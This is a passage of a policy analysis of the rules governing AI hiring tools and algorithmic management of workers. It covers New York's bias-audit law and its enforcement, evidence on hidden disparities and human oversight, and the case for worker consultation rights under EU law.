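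American states have done more. Besides the Illinois and Connecticut amendments, California has required employers since October 2025 to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years, far longer than the EU's minimum. Maryland has banned facial recognition in job interviews since 2020 unless the applicant signs a waiver, though Salvi del Pero and Verhagen doubt that applicants have much choice about signing. Colorado passed a broader risk-based law in 2024, but its legislature postponed the start date.

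### New York's compulsory audits

New York City offers the best evidence on how duties like these work in practice. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must obtain an independent bias audit each year, which assesses whether the tool's results differ between groups such as sexes or races. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city has enforced the law since 5 July 2023 and can fine offenders. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

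Gerchick et al. (2025) looked for every public audit report up to early November 2024 and found only 44, covering 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. This figure doesn't measure compliance, because some of the other companies may not hire in the city or may not use a tool that the law covers. But the employer makes the first judgement about whether its tool "substantially" assists a decision, and can avoid an audit by deciding that it does not.

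In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The audit called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, as RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. None of the 17 has been proved, but differences of judgement can't easily explain such a wide gap.

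The failure arose partly because officials had particular trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). From the outside, an employer that ignores the law looks the same as one that uses no AI. The law relies on employers to announce that it applies to them, so the agency needs another way to find out which ones it covers, such as inspections or asking vendors for customer lists. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

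### What an audit can miss

Even an honest audit can miss bias if it measures the wrong thing. Auditors in New York calculate the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. In US practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

Suppose a company uses the same vendor's software for two jobs, and 100 Black and 100 White applicants apply for each:

| | Black applicants who pass | White applicants who pass | Impact ratio |
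|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 for Black applicants |
| Job B | 65 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 0.85 for White applicants |
| Both jobs pooled | 105 of 200 | 115 of 200 | 0.91 for Black applicants |

Job A is well below the threshold. But Black applicants do better than White applicants in job B, so pooling the two jobs hides the disparity in job A, which still affects the Black applicants who wanted that job.

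*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in real data from 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022, all screened with software from Pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each job, Pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in Pymetrics' database, and the model then determined whether each applicant was recommended. Overall, 58.3% of White applications and 52.5% of Black ones were recommended, a ratio of 0.90, and no racial group's ratio fell below 0.8.

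The researchers then took each job separately, as US guidelines require. They tested the 772 positions for which at least 30 Black applicants had stated their race, and counted a position as adverse only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. By that standard, 17.6% of the positions were adverse to Black applicants. With so many tests, some positions will appear adverse by chance, and correcting for this lowered the share to 10.6%. These positions tended to have many applicants. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to positions with an adverse result.

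The result is more worrying because Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every model, and the games contained no names or other obvious signs of race. However, only about 40% of applicants stated their race, and the data come from one vendor and end in 2022. A low ratio also does not prove unlawful discrimination, because an employer may be able to show that the test measures what the job requires. The study still shows that auditors should report results for each job. New York's rules allow an audit to pool data from several employers, which can hide important differences.

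Bommasani and colleagues also found a harm that impact ratios don't measure. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the software rejected 4% all ten times, more than chance would predict if the decisions were independent. Some employers used the same model, so a rejection by one meant rejection by the others. The vendor can detect this pattern but an employer that audits only its own hiring cannot, which is a good argument for putting duties on providers as well as deployers.

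### Human oversight

The AI Act also relies on people to catch a system's mistakes. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington tested whether people do this by asking 528 participants to choose between candidates for 16 occupations, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI. Participants with no AI, or an unbiased one, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Some followed biased advice even when they thought it was poor. Taking a test of unconscious associations before choosing made participants 13% more likely to pick candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes about the job.

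The participants were online volunteers with nothing at stake, and recruiters with the training and authority that the Act requires might do better. The candidates were also similarly qualified, so following the recommendation rarely meant choosing someone worse. But bias can work this way in practice too, when each recommendation looks reasonable and a pattern appears only across hundreds of them. Even a well-trained reviewer who sees one application at a time has little chance of noticing that pattern unless someone provides figures for each group.

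People overrule software when they have time. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier research in which recruiters with fewer applications shortlisted between 18% and 31% of the candidates an algorithm had ranked in the bottom half. The positions in their own data drew an average of 2,404 applications. A recruiter who spent two minutes on each application would need two full working weeks per position, so recruiters probably never review most of the people the software rejects. Human oversight of this kind works only if the employer pays for the time it takes.

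### How to find out whether the duties work

From December 2027, new and redesigned hiring tools must meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act, but unchanged older tools are exempt. The exemption will at least let regulators compare impact ratios, job by job, for the same tool before and after a redesign. Comparing new tools with old ones would be misleading, because vendors may leave their worst products unchanged. If the ratios barely moved after tools came under the Act, its requirements would be producing paperwork without making hiring fairer.

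Human oversight is easier to test. Airport security services insert fake images of weapons into luggage scans to see whether staff spot them. An employer or regulator could likewise insert recommendations it knows to be wrong into recruiters' ordinary work and count how many they correct. If trained recruiters corrected few of them, human oversight could not substitute for testing the software.

In New York, the Comptroller could repeat the review of the 32 companies after the city has made its promised changes. If city officials then found about as many problems as the auditors did, the earlier failure would look like one of enforcement, which money and staff can fix. If officials still missed most of them, the more likely cause would be the law's reliance on employers to identify themselves. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect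 employees. The study's value will depend on access to data like those that Pymetrics voluntarily gave Bommasani and colleagues, and few vendors have volunteered as much.

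## The case for giving workers and their representatives rights

A warehouse could use software to set a pace that few people of any race or sex can keep up for a whole shift, and the software could still pass a bias audit and handle workers' data lawfully. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (2026), the labour-law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano say that privacy law was never meant to deal with unreasonable targets, unfair schedules or excessive pressure. They and the trade unions want workers to have a say in which systems an employer introduces and how it sets them up.

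The argument for these rights rests on the unequal bargaining power of employers and workers. A firm can usually replace a worker who objects more easily than the worker can find another job, so using an individual right, such as asking for an explanation, is risky. A union or a works council (a body elected by a firm's employees to represent them) can object without revealing who complained. It can also negotiate over the system itself, while an individual complaint usually concerns one decision.

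### Consent

The inequality is clearest when an employer asks for consent, because applicants may be afraid to refuse. Salvi del Pero and Verhagen add that people who know little about AI may not be able to give informed consent. They quote the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The Board considers it "problematic" for employers to rely on the consent of current or future staff because "it is unlikely to be freely given".

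The chapter also cites a 2019 Australian case. Jeremy Lee worked at a Queensland sawmill that introduced fingerprint scanners to record when staff came and went. When he refused to use them, the company dismissed him. On appeal, the Fair Work Commission, Australia's employment tribunal, found the dismissal unfair. Privacy law required Lee's consent before the company could collect his fingerprints, and the tribunal reasoned that consent given under threat of dismissal would not have been genuine. Lee got this ruling because he was willing to lose his job over the scanners, a risk few workers would take.

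The chapter overstates how much the law relies on consent. Its main text says that the GDPR "requires employers to ask job applicants and workers for their explicit consent" to use their personal data, but footnote 21 correctly lists five other legal grounds. An employer can use bank details to pay wages because the employment contract requires it, and can report those wages to the tax office because the law requires it. To track a delivery van, it might rely on its "legitimate interests", which are a valid ground unless the driver's interests and rights outweigh them. The employer makes that judgment first, and a driver who disagrees has to challenge it.

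Wrongly assuming that employers always need consent makes workers look better protected than they are. Such a requirement would give workers a veto, at least on paper. In practice, an employer that can't rely on consent will often use another legal ground, and the worker has no say either way.

### National rules on employees' data

Article 88 of the GDPR lets EU countries adopt more specific rules on workers' personal data, through legislation or collective agreements. These rules must protect workers' dignity and fundamental rights, particularly when employers monitor staff. Germany is one of the few countries to have adopted such rules. Under its rules, courts must consider how much an employee depends on the employer when judging whether the employee freely consented to the use of their data.

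In 2022 an independent German council of experts nevertheless concluded that the rules did not provide legal certainty. According to Salvi del Pero and Verhagen, it wanted the law to give standard examples of valid and invalid consent, and strongly recommended legislation on AI in employment. In March 2023 the EU's top court added to the uncertainty by holding that a national rule which merely repeats the GDPR's general conditions does not count as a more specific rule under Article 88. The case concerned a law in the state of Hesse, but Germany's main federal provision was almost identical. Two federal ministries drafted an employee data act in October 2024, but the governing coalition collapsed a month later, before the draft reached parliament.

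Collective agreements have limits too. In December 2024 the same court ruled on a German works agreement that allowed an employer to load staff data into Workday's software. It held that such agreements must respect the GDPR's general principles and that judges can review them in full. A works council can therefore negotiate more protection than the GDPR gives, but not less.

### Pressure and surveillance

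TUAC, the union advisory committee, thinks the OECD gave too little weight to harms that privacy law doesn't cover. It objects to the Outlook's claim that AI "generally leads to improved mental health and physical safety". Constantly monitoring workers against targets creates psychosocial risks, which are risks to mental health from the way an employer organises work. The Outlook describes wearable devices that score warehouse workers against picking targets, which leads to stress and burnout when managers also threaten layoffs. Chapter 6 acknowledges that workplace safety rules may not properly cover such risks.

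The OECD's 2022 survey supports TUAC only in part. About three-quarters of workers said that AI had made them work faster (75% in finance and 77% in manufacturing). Among workers managed by AI, the share was higher in finance (85%) but slightly lower in manufacturing (76%), although TUAC writes that it "rises" for this group. Aloisi and De Stefano report that a more recent study by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, links algorithmic performance monitoring to strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. The link may not be causal, because firms where work was already stressful may be more likely to buy monitoring software.

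TUAC also says the Outlook hints that employers can use workers' data for "consequential judgments" but doesn't spell out the danger to unions. This complaint is mainly about emphasis, because the Outlook's final chapter warns about employers using AI to monitor union activity, as TUAC acknowledges. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* cites a later OECD survey of managers, which found that 55% of US firms monitored workers' conversations and communications, compared with 6% in Europe and 8% in Japan. Software that scans messages can pick up talk of forming a union even if the employer bought it for something else.

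### What representatives can demand

Workers' representatives in Spain have had a right to information about algorithms since August 2021. Unions and business associations negotiated the rules after the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that delivery riders were employees. A company must tell its works council the parameters and rules of any algorithm that affects working conditions or access to jobs, but the clause doesn't let the council block a system. The clause is in Spain's general employment statute and applies to other companies as well as digital platforms, although Salvi del Pero and Verhagen describe it as a duty on platforms.

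German works councils have more power, because an employer needs their agreement to introduce technology that can monitor staff behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. Since 2021, councils have also been entitled to an outside expert, at the employer's expense, when AI is under discussion. TUAC gives two examples of what unions have won by bargaining. An agreement in Spanish banking gives staff the right not to be subject to decisions made by algorithms alone. The Teamsters can review technological changes that the American parcel company UPS is planning, so that workers get retraining and keep their jobs.

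The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, contains the most detailed rules of this kind. It covers people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. It forbids platforms to use automated systems to process certain data, such as data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or to predict whether workers will organise. Because these are bans, a worker's consent makes no difference. The directive also requires platforms to:

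- tell workers and their representatives which automated systems they use and what factors matter in decisions;
- have a human take any decision to suspend or close an account;
- explain significant decisions on request, and answer a request for review within two weeks;
- evaluate the effects of their systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved;
- consult representatives about new systems, and pay for an expert to help them if the platform has more than 250 workers in the country.

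The directive's bans apply to self-employed riders, who are also entitled to explanations and human review, but its duty to consult covers only employees. The directive therefore also makes it easier for riders to prove that they are employees.

An EU directive generally gives a rider no rights against a private company until her country writes it into national law. The deadline for doing so was 2 December 2026, and most countries missed it. The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reported that Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had the necessary laws and that about half of the other 24 countries were debating bills. It put the number of people in the EU who work through apps at about 43 million. The day after the deadline, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska,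 2026) reported that four countries had met it. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, judging by *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Stawiska also reported that unions fear some of the late countries will use the occasion to weaken their existing labour laws.

Germany is among the latecomers. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) report that the upper house of parliament called on the government to present a bill before the deadline and suggested making food-delivery platforms employ their riders directly. Many riders work for subcontractors, and a right to consultation does little for them if their formal employer doesn't control the app.

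### Extending the rules to everyone

Most people managed by software don't work for platforms. Aloisi and De Stefano report that, in an October 2026 survey, 42% of the EU's small and medium-sized firms and somewhat larger "mid-caps" used AI or algorithmic management. The AI Act covers conventional employers, but not software that falls outside its definition of AI. In late 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management in all workplaces. In *Fostering AI resilience in the EU labour market*, Goodger, Valetto and Kuiper (2026) want that law to extend the directive's consultation and transparency requirements to every sector.

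Only the Commission can propose such a law, and it plans to respond with a Quality Jobs Act. It had not published a proposal by 30 November 2026, but Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission vice-president responsible, hoped for one in early December, with a chapter on algorithmic management. The act may be modest. Goodger and colleagues note that the Commission's 2025 roadmap concentrates on enforcing existing protections and limits new rules to "targeted complementary measures". Susanna Salovaara, who heads the Finnish unions' office in Brussels, fears that the political climate will weaken the reform, according to Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026).

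Aloisi and De Stefano would go much further and require employers to assess the risks to equality, health, autonomy and collective rights before introducing a system and for as long as they use it, and to suspend it if it proves harmful. Employers would remain responsible for software they buy from a vendor. Aloisi and De Stefano also insist on bargaining, because workers who hear about a system shortly before it is installed have no real influence over it. The AI Act requires employers to inform workers in advance, but not to negotiate with them.

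### The case against

Algorithmic management can also allocate tasks better, prevent accidents and match work to people's preferences. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, warns that treating it all as "digital Taylorism" (after the engineer who timed factory workers' movements) could lead the EU to overregulate tools that might improve jobs. It wants regulation to target harmful design choices. This is a good argument against banning whole categories of software, but it does little to weaken the case for bargaining. CEPS itself says the problem is "what is optimised and who optimises it", and the unions want to negotiate over that.

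Employers can also point out that the EU already has a general consultation law. A 2002 directive requires firms with at least 50 employees or establishments with at least 20, as each country chooses, to inform and consult representatives about decisions likely to change work substantially. A new scheduling system may well qualify. They can argue that another law would add paperwork and that governments should enforce the one they have. But the directive doesn't mention algorithms, so representatives may not learn that a software update has changed how managers assess staff.

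The larger problem is that many workers have no representatives. In 2020 only 15.8% of workers in OECD countries belonged to a union, and collective agreements covered 32.1%, according to TUAC's response to the Outlook. Giving representatives rights doesn't help workplaces that have none, unless the law also makes it easier to elect them. These rights are also poorly suited to hiring, because works councils represent employees, not rejected applicants. German works councils do have to approve an employer's guidelines for selecting staff, even if AI drew them up, but employees don't always want what applicants want. Collective rights therefore suit monitoring, scheduling and pay better than recruitment, where applicants still need discrimination law and testing of AI tools.

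### Does consultation work?

In the Outlook's surveys, TUAC reports, workplaces that used AI were much less likely to expose workers to heavy loads, long hours or loud noise if they had a union, works council or safety committee. This is encouraging, but workplaces with and without representation may also differ in size, industry and management. Noise and heavy loads also have little to do with software, and representatives may have reduced them years before AI arrived. It would help to make the same comparison among workplaces without AI. If the gap were just as wide there, representation would seem to benefit workers in general, but the surveys would provide no evidence of its effect on AI.

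*Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) describes an OECD laboratory experiment with workers at three German manufacturing firms. The workers used a simulated algorithmic management system whose design could be changed to affect both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council members then discussed the design and agreed on a version that they believed would keep the productivity gains and improve job quality.

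The simulation shows that agreement is possible. It is weaker evidence of what happens afterwards, because the benefits were judged by the participants themselves. Aloisi and De Stefano overstate the result when they write that consultation "preserved productivity gains while improving job quality". German works councils also have an unusually strong legal position, so managers elsewhere might concede less. Milanez calls for further experiments with more participants, in other sectors and countries.

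In the OECD's 2025 survey of managers, almost two-thirds said that their firm consulted workers or their representatives about algorithmic management. But managers were describing their own firms, and TUAC points out that the consultations were mainly with other managers. TUAC also cites evidence from the Nordic countries that algorithmic management does less harm where workers have substantial influence over company decisions. If both points are right, the survey figure overstates how many firms do the kind of consultation that helps. Employers also have their own reasons to consult workers properly. In five of the six countries surveyed, staff resistance was the second most common reason, after cost, that managers gave for their firm not using these tools.

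A randomised trial could show whether consultation causes better outcomes. Suppose a company plans to install the same scheduling software in 90 warehouses. It could randomly assign 30 to have workers' representatives negotiate the settings before launch, 30 to have managers only inform staff in advance, and 30 to follow the company's normal practice. It would have to randomise whole warehouses, because colleagues on the same shift share one system. Researchers would compare output, injuries, sick leave and resignations over a year or two, and interview people who left as well as those who stayed. If the first group had fewer injuries and resignations for the same output, unions would have strong evidence for bargaining. If the second group did as well as the first, advance notice of the kind the AI Act requires might be enough.

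Companies may be reluctant to take part in experiments, but unions can help to recruit workers. *Algorithm as Boss or Coworker?* describes a randomised field experiment with members of one of Asia's largest delivery riders' unions, all of whom worked for the leading food-delivery app. The experiment tested how riders and algorithms work together. A similar partnership with a union could test consultation.

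Because some countries missed the deadline for adopting the Platform Work Directive, researchers could also run a rougher test. They could follow riders for the same platform in countries that adopted the rules on time and in countries that were late, and see whether injuries and account closures fell earlier in the first group. They would have to separate the effect of consultation from that of the directive's other changes, particularly the easier route to employee status.
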